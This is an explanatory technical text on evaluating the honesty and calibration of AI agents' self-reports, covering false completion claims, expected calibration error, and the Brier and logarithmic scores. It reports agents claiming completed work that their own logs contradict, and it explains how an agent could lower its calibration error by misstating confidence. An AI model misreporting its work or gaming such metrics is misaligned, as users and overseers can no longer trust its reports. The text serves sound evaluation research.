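*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) provides the data to calculate this ratio for recent coding agents. Zeng and colleagues gave nine models 69 programming tasks. Each task is a chain of 5 to 15 large requests, or steps, and the agent builds on its own earlier code. A separate check, mostly using tests that the agent can't see, grades each step. Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports without being shown which model had done the work or whether the work had passed. When Zeng and colleagues had 209 of the steps labelled a second time, the labels matched in 94.5% of comparisons.

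The agent reported the step as complete and named no shortcoming on 52% of failed steps and 73% of passed steps. It named a specific unresolved problem on another 26% of failed steps, cited the time limit on 3%, and left no final report on 19%.

The likelihood ratio of a clean report is therefore 0.73/0.52 = 1.4. If a user thinks a step has a 50% chance of having passed (odds of 1 to 1), a clean report raises that chance to 58% (odds of 1.4 to 1). Raising it from 50% to 95% would require a ratio of 19. An agent would reach that ratio if, for example, it gave clean reports for 95% of the steps that passed and only 5% of the steps that failed.

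The same ratio, 1.4, accounts for the failure rate that Zeng and colleagues observed after clean reports. Across all steps, 35% passed, so the odds of success were 0.54. Multiplying these odds by 1.4 gives 0.76, or a 43% chance of success. The remaining 57% matches the share of steps with a clean report that failed.

Some models' reports are more informative than others'. Zeng and colleagues give failure rates before and after a clean report for three models, and the ratios can be calculated from these rates.

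| Model | Steps that failed | Steps with a clean report that failed | Likelihood ratio | A 50% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% | 2.1 | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% | 1.7 | 63% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% | 1.3 | 57% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% | 1.4 | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 reported gaps in 68% of its failed steps and Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model did so in more than 37%. This makes their reports more informative when they list no gaps, although a quarter of Opus 5.5's reports that listed none were wrong.

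The absence of a clean report is also only weak evidence that a step failed. It occurred on 27% of passed steps and 48% of failed ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.56, which lowers a 50% estimate that the step passed to 36%. This group includes both missing reports and reports that name a problem, so a named problem alone may be stronger evidence.

A likelihood ratio is easier to apply to a new setting than the share of claims that are false, because it does not change with the success rate as long as *s* and *f* stay the same. But *s* and *f* may differ between settings. An agent might easily recognise a compiler error but fail to notice that it has misread a specification, so *f* could change when the agent moves to different work, even if its success rate held steady.

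Some failures in this data are also debatable evidence of false claims. Steps that required faster code passed only if the code ran faster than a reference solution. Of the speed steps that missed full credit, 88.2% produced correct output but weren't fast enough. An agent that called such a step complete may have been wrong only about the speed required to pass.

### Claims that contradict the agent's own records

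A claim of success can count as false because the work failed an outside check, or because the claim conflicts with evidence the agent already had. These standards can give very different rates of false claims for the same reports.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, had coding agents build or improve other AI agents from a written requirement, then compared the coding agents' final reports with the logs, the delivered files and the feedback received during the work. The researchers did not count a report as false just because the work later failed hidden test cases. The coding agents claimed completion in 40 reports, 9 of which (22.5%) conflicted with the records. They admitted partial completion or failure in another 21, and none of those conflicted with the records.

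In one of the contradicted reports, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that the final version of its program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In another, Qwen3.6 described a web-research agent as complete and validated, with all citations resolving, but in the previous round the grader had scored both practice cases 5 out of 100 and reported no matching citations.

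The rate is much higher if "complete" means that the delivered agent meets the requirement. For agents built from scratch, the building agents claimed completion in 23 reports, and the records contradicted 6 of them, or 26%. But only 3 of the 50 deliveries in that group scored above 50 out of 100 on the hidden cases, so at least 20 of the 23 completion reports, or 87%, were about an agent that scored 50 or less. A user deciding whether to rely on a delivered agent needs the claims checked against outcomes, while checking them against the records is better for finding false claims that the building agent could have avoided by reading its own logs.

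The rate of false claims also depends on whether one counts deliveries or executions. Wang and colleagues also checked what the delivered agents reported when they ran. In 13 of 33 deliveries that extended an existing product (39%), at least one of six test executions contained a completion claim that the records contradicted. If such claims were independent and equally likely in every execution, a rate of 8% per execution would produce that figure.

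Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real coding sessions against records and found at least one false or unsupported statement in 162 of them (37.2%). Longer reports have more chances to contain such a statement. The reports in their later test of automatic detectors had almost six checkable statements each, and about a fifth of those statements were unfaithful, judging by the detectors' published precision and recall. The 37.2% would be lower if only serious errors counted, and could be higher if measured per session, because a session can contain several reports.

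Their count also includes statements that have nothing to do with whether the task succeeded. In one session, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when it was actually 10. The agent had saved the files correctly but described the result wrongly. In another session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and wrote "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, and the pull request that the user wanted updated had not changed. Only the second report was a false success claim. It is better to record the two kinds of error separately, because a combined count doesn't show how often claims of success are true, and a count of false success claims alone leaves out errors like the wrong number of pending items.

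| Source | What counts as false | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, τ²-bench | Closing message claims completion, but the outcome check fails | Failed conversations | 35.6% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Status is "success", but the outcome check fails | Failed runs with a status | 75.8% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Clean report, but the outcome check fails | Failed steps | 52% |
| Wang and colleagues | Agent's records contradict the final report | Reports asserting completion | 22.5% |
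| Yang and colleagues | At least one statement that the records contradict or don't support | Sampled work reports | 37.2% |

These rates can't be used to rank the agents or the kinds of work, but those based on an outcome check can at least be converted to a common denominator. Zeng and colleagues found that 65% of steps failed and 52% of those ended in a false clean report, or about 34% of all steps, compared with 6.2% of conversations on τ²-bench. Rates based on the agent's records can't be converted this way, because a report can match the records when the work failed and contradict them when the work is fine.

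### False claims at a confidence threshold

When the agent states a probability of success, the evaluator has to choose the minimum confidence *t* that counts as a claim. The *false-trust rate* at *t* is the share of all attempts that fail despite a stated confidence of at least *t*. If a user accepts every attempt at or above *t*, this is the share of all attempts that they accept wrongly.

| Threshold | Accepted attempts | False-trust rate | Share of accepted attempts that failed | Successes rejected |
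|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 64% | 64% | 0 of 36 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 46% | 57.5% | 2 of 36 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 25% | 50% | 11 of 36 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 36 of 36 |

Raising the threshold never increases the false-trust rate, because the user accepts fewer attempts. In the example, moving from 0.5 to 0.8 nearly halves the rate, but half of the accepted attempts still fail. A false-trust rate published without the number of accepted attempts can therefore make an agent that reports low confidence seem good at detecting its own failures. If the agent in the example subtracted 0.3 from every confidence value, its false-trust rate at a threshold of 0.5 would drop from 46% to 25%, although the new values would distinguish failures from successes no better than the old ones.

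Comparing the rate with the agent's stated confidences gives a better idea of whether the rate is too high. If those confidences were calibrated, 5 of the 50 attempts at 0.9 and 9 of the 30 attempts at 0.7 would be failures, so a user with a threshold of 0.5 would accept 14 failures. That user actually accepts 46. A user with a threshold of 0.8 would accept 5 failures if the confidences were calibrated, but actually accepts 25.

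## Expected calibration error and reliability diagrams

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) compares stated confidence with the success rate at every level of confidence and averages the differences. Unlike the false-trust rate, it doesn't require a threshold.

### Computing ECE

1. Sort the attempts into bins of similar stated confidence, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on.
2. In each bin, compute the mean stated confidence and the success rate.
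3. Take the absolute difference between the two.
4. Multiply each difference by the bin's share of all attempts, and add up the results.

If *w* is a bin's share of the attempts, *c̄* its mean confidence and *ȳ* its success rate, then

ECE = Σ *w* |*c̄* − *ȳ*|,

where the sum runs over all bins. The agent in the example reports only three values, and each can have its own bin.

| Stated confidence | Attempts | Success rate | Difference | Share × difference |
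|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| **All** | **100** | **0.36** | | **ECE = 0.38** |

On average, then, the agent's stated confidence is 38 percentage points away from its success rate. The word "expected" is a little misleading because evaluators compute ECE from a sample. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) prefer to read the E as "estimated". They describe 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice.

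Because ECE measures differences in percentage points, it can make a serious error about rare events look small. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a probability of 0.001 when the true rate is 0.01. Similarly, an agent that always reports 0.999 confidence and succeeds 99% of the time has an ECE of only 0.009, but it fails ten times as often as its reports imply, which could matter a lot to someone who runs it unattended.

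### Reading a reliability diagram

A *reliability diagram* plots the success rate against the stated confidence, with one point for each bin. A perfectly calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The example has points at (0.4, 0.1), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.5), all well below the diagonal. The ECE is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of attempts in each bin. The points still rise from left to right, so the agent succeeds more often when it is more confident.

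Kaddour and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for their reviewing agents, and every curve fell far below the diagonal. For code changes that failed, 62% of the agents' estimated probabilities of success were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for working changes were below 0.3.

Lane recommends placing each point at the bin's mean confidence rather than at the bin's centre. If a bin runs from 0.9 to 1 and every report in it is exactly 0.9, a point at the centre would overstate the agent's confidence by 0.05.

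A good diagram also shows how many attempts each point represents, usually with a bar chart underneath. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Gemini's estimates of its chance of success before starting work averaged 99%, so nearly all of them must fall at the far right of the diagram. Any points further left would be based on very few attempts.

The number of attempts also determines how far a point could stray from the diagonal by chance. The agent in the example succeeded in 25 of its 50 attempts at 0.9. If it were calibrated and its attempts were independent, it would succeed in between 41 and 48 of them about 94% of the time. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, draw this kind of range around the diagonal as a "consistency band". They warn that their bands assume independent cases, and repeated attempts at one task often aren't independent.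 In the example, the five attempts at each of tasks 1 to 10 all had the same result, so these 50 attempts are closer to ten observations. Even so, a calibrated agent would fail five or more of ten independent tasks at 0.9 only about once in 600 times.

### ECE and the overconfidence gap

The overconfidence gap can be written as a sum over the same bins:

gap = Σ *w* (*c̄* − *ȳ*).

The gap differs from ECE only in omitting the absolute value. If every bin is overconfident, the two are equal, as in the example, where both are 0.38. If every bin is underconfident, the gap is the negative of the ECE. When some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, their errors cancel in the gap but not in the ECE, so the ECE is larger than the gap's absolute value.

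Evaluators should report both ECE and the gap, defined as mean confidence minus success rate. ECE doesn't show the direction of the errors, and in the gap, overconfidence in some bins can cancel underconfidence in others. Together they show how much of the ECE comes from each direction. Overconfident bins contribute (ECE + gap)/2, and underconfident bins contribute (ECE − gap)/2.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, report both measures for this reason. In one test, a model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses how long the person will live, and states the probability that the guess is off by no more than a certain number of years. Life tables supply the true probability. The last two columns below are derived from the published figures for four of the 11 models.

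| Model | Mean confidence | Success rate | Gap | ECE | From overconfidence | From underconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.268 | 0.267 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.104 | 0.124 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| GPT-o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | −0.001 | 0.029 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | −0.042 | 0.063 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

GPT-o3's ECE shows that it made small errors in both directions, although its gap alone would suggest that it was almost perfectly calibrated. (Claude Haiku 3's ECE is slightly below its gap only because of rounding.)

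### Constant reports get a perfect ECE

Suppose an agent with the same 36 successes reports 0.36 on all 100 attempts. All attempts fall into one bin, where the mean confidence and the success rate are both 0.36, so the ECE is 0. But like the reports of the agent that always said 0.6, these reports can't help a user decide which results to check. The original agent's reports are more useful for that, even though its ECE is 0.38.

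Gros and Devanbu (2025) call this problem "bucket collapse" in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*. They estimate which lines of generated code need repair, and they warn that collapse sometimes follows Platt scaling, a method that fits a two-parameter curve from stated confidence to observed success. If confidence is a weak predictor of success, the fitted curve is nearly flat, and every adjusted report is close to the average success rate. A developer who sees ECE drop after such an adjustment should therefore check whether the reports still vary.

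An agent can lower its ECE without knowing its success rate by replacing every report with the average of its reports. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that this never increases the ECE, whatever the outcomes. A constant report leaves only one bin, whose error is the size of the overconfidence gap, and the ECE of the original reports can't be smaller than that. They also show that averaging never increases the other calibration measures known at the time.

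### The choice of bins can decide the result

Suppose an agent reports 0.6 on 50 attempts and succeeds on 80% of them, then reports 0.8 on another 50 and succeeds on 60%. If the two values have separate bins, the ECE is

0.5 × |0.6 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.20.

If they share a bin, the mean confidence and the success rate are both 0.7, so the ECE is 0. An evaluator who used only two bins, split at 0.5, would conclude that this agent was perfectly calibrated, although it succeeds less often when it is more confident.

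Splitting a bin can raise the ECE but never lower it. The ECE is therefore smallest with a single bin, where it equals the size of the overconfidence gap, and largest with a separate bin for every attempt, where it equals the average absolute difference between confidence and outcome. In the running example, these limits are 0.38 and 0.51.

Tiny changes in the reports can produce the upper limit. If the agent had written 0.9001, 0.9002 and so on instead of repeating 0.9, and had varied its other values in the same way, a method that gives every distinct value its own bin would return 0.51, even though the reports would mean the same to a user. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies these jumps mathematically.

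The number of bins also matters with real data. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and got three very different diagrams. Lu, Wu and colleagues compared versions of an image classifier using 5 bins and 2,000 bins in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025). The relationship between calibration error and predictive quality reversed between the two bin counts, so the choice of bin count could decide which version seemed better calibrated. More bins also leave fewer attempts in each, which inflates the ECE of small samples by chance. Evaluators therefore need to report the number and type of bins with any ECE they publish, and two agents' ECEs are comparable only if they were computed in the same way.

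### Honest reports can have a higher ECE

A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when the agent reports the probability it believes. ECE is not one, so an agent trained to minimise it can score better by reporting a probability it does not believe.

Suppose an agent correctly believes that 50 of its attempts each have a 20% chance of success and the other 50 each have an 80% chance. If it reports 0.2 and 0.8, it is perfectly calibrated in the long run, but in any one sample the success rates will differ slightly from 20% and 80%, and the expected ECE is about 0.045. If it reports 0.5 on every attempt, all 100 fall in one bin, where the random deviations of the two groups partly cancel, and the expected ECE is about 0.032. Training on ECE would therefore favour reporting 0.5 every time, even though this leaves out what the agent knows about which attempts are more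 likely to succeed.

The effect is stronger when an honest agent uses many different values. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, the true chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster almost never repeats a value, so without wider bins its ECE is at least 1/3 however many forecasts it makes. The ECE of a forecaster that always says 0.5 shrinks towards 0 as it makes more forecasts. Binning reduces the honest forecaster's disadvantage but doesn't remove it. According to Lu and colleagues, with *n* forecasts in *m* bins, the honest forecaster's error is on the order of √(*m*/*n*), compared with 1/√*n* for the constant forecaster.

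An agent that learns its results along the way can do better still. Suppose it makes 40 attempts with a true 50% chance of success, then 30 that it knows will fail and 30 that it knows will succeed. If 23 of the first 40 succeed, honest reports give an ECE of 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.575| = 0.03. But if the agent also reports 0.5 on six of the attempts it knows will fail, the bin at 0.5 contains 23 successes in 46 attempts, and the ECE is 0. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) gives a similar example. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of the incentive to misreport, and it found that all existing measures were far from truthful when outcomes arrive between forecasts. Evaluators can prevent this particular trick by withholding the grades until the agent has made all its reports.

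### Repairs and their costs

**Equal-mass bins** each contain the same number of attempts, which avoids nearly empty bins. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-mass bins estimated the true calibration error more accurately than equal-width bins did. However, a bin may cover a wide range of confidence where the agent reports few values.

Bins with equal numbers of attempts also work badly when many reports are identical. If software sorts the 100 attempts in the running example by confidence, leaves ties in task order and cuts the list into ten equal bins, it puts tasks 1 and 2 in a bin with a 100% success rate and tasks 9 and 10 in one with a 0% success rate. The agent reported 0.9 for all four tasks. The ECE rises from 0.38 to 0.42 only because of how the software ordered the ties.

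Roelofs and colleagues also propose a way to choose the number of equal-mass bins. Starting from one, they add bins until a bin has a lower success rate than the bin below it in confidence, then use the last number before that happens. They tested this on ten image classifiers by using the resulting ECE to choose a recalibration method (a way of adjusting the stated confidences afterwards). For seven classifiers, this led to the same choice as using their best estimate of the true calibration error, while ordinary ECE did so for three. But the method assumes that success rises with confidence. For the agent that succeeds more often at 0.6 than at 0.8, it would stop at one bin and return an ECE of 0.

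**Squared and maximum versions** of the ECE give more weight to large errors. The squared version averages the squared differences, which gives 0.146 in the example. Its square root, 0.38, is on the same scale as the ECE but is not the average difference. An agent that is off by 0.5 on a tenth of its attempts and accurate on the rest has an ECE of 0.05 and a root-mean-square error of 0.16. The maximum version takes only the largest difference, which is 0.4 in the example. It suits uses where the worst case matters, but a single attempt can determine it. If the agent in the example made one extra attempt at 0.05 confidence and succeeded, the maximum would rise to 0.95, while the ECE would rise by less than 0.01.

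**Truthful versions** remove the penalty for honesty. Hartline and colleagues and Lu and colleagues multiply each bin's difference by the bin's share of attempts before squaring it:

Σ (*w* (*c̄* − *ȳ*))².

Honest reports then have the lowest expected error, though other reports can tie with them. For the agent with 20% and 80% chances, honest reports and a constant 0.5 both have an expected error of 0.0016, so the agent no longer gains by hiding what it knows, but gains nothing by revealing it. When Lu and colleagues used truthful measures on their image classifiers, the trend stayed the same with 5 and 2,000 bins. The measured error is hard to interpret because it tends to shrink as the bins get smaller. However, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* proves that when outcomes arrive between reports, no measure can be exactly truthful and still reliably distinguish calibrated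 forecasters from miscalibrated ones.

**Smooth ECE** does away with bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, take each attempt's outcome minus its confidence and spread this error over nearby confidence values with a bell-shaped curve *K* of width *σ*. Errors of opposite sign cancel if they are close together but not if they are far apart. Adding up what remains gives

∫ |(1/*N*) Σ *K*(*t*, *c*)(*y* − *c*)| d*t*,

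where *N* is the number of attempts, the sum runs over them, and the integral over confidence levels *t* runs from 0 to 1. A wider curve never gives a larger result, so there is exactly one width at which the result equals *σ*, and that value is the smooth ECE. The user has no setting to choose, and tiny changes in the reports can't make the result jump.

Błasiok and Nakkiran also prove that the smooth ECE stays close to a natural measure of miscalibration, the smallest average change in the reports that would make the agent calibrated. If that change is *d*, the smooth ECE lies between *d*/2 and 2√*d*. For the agent that reports 0.6 and 0.8 in the wrong order, the smooth ECE is about 0.12, and moving every report by 0.1, to 0.7, would make the agent calibrated.

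In the running example, the smooth ECE is again 0.38, because the agent is overconfident at every level and no errors cancel. But the matching reliability diagram also uses 0.38 as its smoothing width, which blurs most of the detail. The curve would show success rates of about 32% at a confidence of 0.4 and 41% at 0.9, when the real rates are 10% and 50%. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) adds that these diagrams leave out sharpness, which makes it harder to compare some recalibration methods.

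**CORP**, the method of Dimitriadis and colleagues, derives its bins from the data. It starts with a separate group for each reported value, in order of confidence. Whenever a group has a lower success rate than the group before it, the method merges the two, and it continues until the success rate never falls as confidence rises. Statisticians call this isotonic regression. Each merged group appears as a horizontal segment in the resulting diagram. For one of the Niamey rain forecasts, the method merged all values from 40% to 81% into a single group in which it rained 48% of the time.

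CORP has no settings to choose, and in simulations its estimates had smaller errors than those from ordinary bins at every sample size. It also measures miscalibration, as the amount by which the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome would fall if each reported confidence were replaced by its group's success rate. However, it assumes that the success rate never falls as confidence rises, so for the agent with 0.6 and 0.8 in the wrong order, it draws a flat line at 0.7. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) points out that such flat segments signal unreliable forecasts, but here the flat line hides that the agent did worse when it was more confident.

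None of these repairs detects an agent that always reports its average success rate.

| Measure | Running example | 0.6 and 0.8 in the wrong order | Always 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, one bin per reported value | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0 |
| ECE, a single bin | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared version, one bin per value | 0.146 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Maximum version, one bin per value | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Smooth ECE | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0 |
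| CORP miscalibration | 0.146 | 0.03 | 0 |

### Agents that report only round numbers

Many language models favour round numbers. In the lifespan test, Michael and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o gave rounded confidences every time, while DeepSeek-R1 did so 29% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 18%. When an agent uses only a few values, each value can be its own bin, which matches the definition of calibration directly. Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend this over their own method in such cases, and give the example of Finnish rain forecasts that use only multiples of 10%.

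Equal-width bins are risky here because round confidence values tend to fall exactly on the bin edges. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at each of three confidence levels and succeeds on 13 at 0.8, 20 at 0.85 and 17 at 0.9. With one bin per value, the ECE is 0.12. With bins of width 0.1 that include their lower edge, 0.8 and 0.85 share a bin and the ECE is 0.02. If the bins include their upper edge instead, 0.85 and 0.9 share a bin and the ECE is 0.08.

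Using the reported values as bins works less well when some of them are rare. An agent that reports whole percentages can choose from 101 values, so after 100 attempts many bins could contain only one attempt. Evaluators can merge rare values with their neighbours, but they should fix the rule before seeing the outcomes, because otherwise they could lower the ECE by merging values whose errors cancel. It also makes sense to keep reports of exactly 1.0 separate, as Michael and colleagues do, because a single failure refutes them.

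## The Brier score and other scoring rules

An agent can get an ECE of 0 just by always reporting its average success rate. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, reflects both calibration and discrimination, so the same agent doesn't get a perfect result. It is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*c* − *y*)²,

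where *N* is the number of attempts and the sum runs over them. Lower is better. A score of 0 requires a report of 1 on every success and 0 on every failure, and the worst possible score is 1. An agent that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

| Stated confidence | Successes × squared error | Failures × squared error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 × 0.01 | 25 × 0.81 | 20.5 |
| 0.7 | 9 × 0.09 | 21 × 0.49 | 11.1 |
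| 0.4 | 2 × 0.36 | 18 × 0.16 | 3.6 |
| **All** | | | **35.2** |

Dividing by 100 attempts gives the agent in the running example a Brier score of 0.352, which is worse than if it had reported 0.5 every time. More than half of the total comes from the 25 failed attempts at tasks 6 to 10, where the agent reported 0.9. The calculation uses no bins, so an evaluator can't change the result by grouping the reports differently.

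### Why honest reports get the best expected score

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the agent reports *c*. The expected squared difference is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²
= (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The agent's report affects only the (*c* − *p*)² term of the expected score, which is smallest when *c* = *p*. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule. If the agent believes its chance of success is 0.36 and reports 0.36, it expects a score of 0.23. If it reports 0.74 instead, it expects 0.37. Understating the chance raises the expected score as much as overstating it by the same amount.

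A proper scoring rule gives an agent an incentive to report what it believes, but it doesn't make the agent's beliefs accurate. An agent that wrongly believes it has a 90% chance of success still expects its best score from reporting 0.9.

The absolute error, |*c* − *y*|, might seem a more natural choice because it doesn't square anything, but it isn't proper. Its expected value is

*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*c* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*c*.

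This expected error is linear in *c*, so the agent minimizes it by reporting 0 if *p* is below 0.5 and 1 if *p* is above 0.5. An agent that believes its chance of success is 0.36 expects an error of 0.46 if it reports 0.36, but only 0.36 if it reports 0. In the running example, the mean absolute error is 0.51, and the agent could have lowered it to 0.36 by reporting 0 on all 100 attempts, including the 25 at tasks it always solves.

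### The logarithmic score

The *logarithmic score*, or log loss, is −ln *c* for a success and −ln(1 − *c*) for a failure, averaged over attempts. Like the Brier score, it is proper, and lower is better. The two differ mainly for reports close to certainty. A failed attempt has a log score of 2.3 if the agent reported 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99, 6.9 at 0.999, and infinity at 1. The Brier score for a single attempt is never more than 1.

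The heavier penalty is useful when failures are rare but serious. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time, always reporting 0.999 instead of the correct 0.99 raises its Brier score by less than 1% but its logarithmic score by 25%.

However, a single failure at a confidence of 1 makes the average logarithmic score infinite, and an agent that reports whole percentages may well say 100%. Evaluators therefore limit how close a reported confidence can be to 0 or 1 before they compute the score. Hathidara uses limits of 0.001 and 0.999. The choice of limits can affect the score more than the agent's behaviour does. If the agent in the example had said 1 wherever it said 0.9, its Brier score would rise from 0.352 to 0.397. Its logarithmic score would rise from 1.00 to 2.12 with Hathidara's limits, and to 3.85 with limits of one in a million. The Brier score is the safer default for agents that state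 their confidence in round numbers, and anyone who publishes a logarithmic score should give the limits.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

An agent can get a poor Brier score because its confidence is at the wrong level, because it can't tell its successes from its failures, or because its tasks are hard to predict. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate these causes:

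Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

As before, *w* is a bin's share of the attempts, *c̄* is its mean confidence and *ȳ* is its success rate. The success rate over all attempts is *p*.

| Part | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Σ *w* (*c̄* − *ȳ*)² | 0.146 |
| Resolution | Σ *w* (*ȳ* − *p*)² | 0.0244 |
| Uncertainty | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.2304 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.146 − 0.0244 + 0.2304 = 0.352** |

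*Reliability* measures miscalibration, despite its name, so lower is better. It is the same quantity as the squared version of the ECE.

*Resolution* measures how much the success rate varies between confidence levels. Higher resolution is better, so the formula subtracts it. The success rate in the example ranges from 10% to 50%, so the agent's reports carry some information. Resolution doesn't depend on whether the success rate rises or falls with confidence. The agent that succeeds on 80% of its attempts at 0.6 and 60% at 0.8 has a resolution of 0.01, and a user who knew about the reversal could still use its reports.

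*Uncertainty* depends only on the success rate. It is largest, at 0.25, when half of the attempts succeed, and shrinks towards 0 as the success rate approaches 0 or 1. It is the same for all reports about the same attempts, but it differs between task sets with different success rates, so Brier scores from those task sets aren't directly comparable.

An agent that reported 0.36 on all 100 attempts would have a reliability and a resolution of 0, so its Brier score would be 0.23, which is better than the original agent's 0.352. The original agent has higher resolution, but its miscalibration raises its score six times as much as its resolution lowers it.

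*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports all three parts for language models answering factual questions. It compares a model's stated confidence with the output of a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether its answer is right. The results below are for Qwen3-14B on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with ten answers to each question. The model answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and 7% of the SimpleQA questions.

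| Questions | Source of confidence | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Stated by the model | 0.184 | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 |
| TriviaQA | Probe | 0.081 | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 |
| SimpleQA | Stated by the model | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 |
| SimpleQA | Probe | 0.076 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 |

The probe has a much lower Brier score on both sets, but for different reasons. On TriviaQA, about half of the improvement comes from better calibration and half from better separation of right and wrong answers. On SimpleQA, almost all of it comes from calibration. The probe gave suitably low numbers for questions the model could rarely answer, but it had almost no ability to pick out the answers that were right. (Uncertainty differs slightly between the two sources because the model sometimes failed to state a valid number.)

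The three parts add up exactly to the Brier score only if all the confidence values in a bin are equal, as they are in the running example. Otherwise, the Brier score equals their sum plus the variance of confidence within bins, minus twice the covariance between confidence and outcome within bins. Xi and colleagues used ten equal-width bins. On a third question set, NQ-open, the parts for Qwen's stated confidence add up to 0.433, but the Brier score is 0.416. They attribute such mismatches to the spread of confidence within bins, but spread alone would make the sum too low. Here it is too high, so answers with higher confidence within a bin must also have been correct more often. The binned resolution leaves out this information. Giving each reported value its own bin removes the mismatch, which is practical if the agent uses only a few values.

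### The Brier skill score

The *Brier skill score* compares an agent with a forecaster that always states the overall success rate:

skill = 1 − Brier score / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

The skill score is 1 for perfect reports, 0 for reports that score the same as the constant, and negative for reports that score worse. In the example it is 1 − 0.352/0.2304 = −0.53. Skill equals resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty, so it is positive only if resolution, which measures how well the reports separate successes from failures, exceeds reliability, which measures miscalibration.

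A low Brier score can come with negative skill. Xi and colleagues' probe has a Brier score of 0.076 on SimpleQA and 0.081 on TriviaQA, but its skill is about −0.25 on SimpleQA and 0.59 on TriviaQA. Always predicting 7% on SimpleQA would have given a lower Brier score than the probe's.

Hathidara's results for agents in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, show why an improvement in the Brier score should be compared with the score from always reporting the success rate. Training the agents' step-by-step confidence with variants of the Brier score lowered the score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But only about 5% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, and always reporting the success rate would have scored in the same range. Hathidara therefore attributes much of the drop to the agents learning how rarely they succeed. The trained agents did show some skill in the first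 three steps of each attempt, where they scored between 0.137 and 0.157, compared with about 0.16 for a constant report.

The skill score compares the agent with a constant forecaster that always predicts the success rate of the attempts being scored. No real forecaster knows that rate in advance, so the comparison is slightly harsh. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the constant forecaster's score is perfect and the skill score is undefined.

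### What recalibration can fix

*Recalibration* replaces each stated confidence with the success rate observed at that confidence. In the example, 0.9 becomes 0.5, 0.7 becomes 0.3 and 0.4 becomes 0.1. Reliability falls to 0, while resolution and uncertainty stay the same. The Brier score falls from 0.352 to 0.206, and skill rises from −0.53 to 0.11.

| Reports | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Mean absolute error |
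|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.352 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Always 0.36 | 0.230 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Recalibrated: 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.206 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Always 0 | 0.360 | infinite | 0.36 |

Both proper scores put the recalibrated reports first and the constant 0 last. The absolute error puts the constant 0 first.

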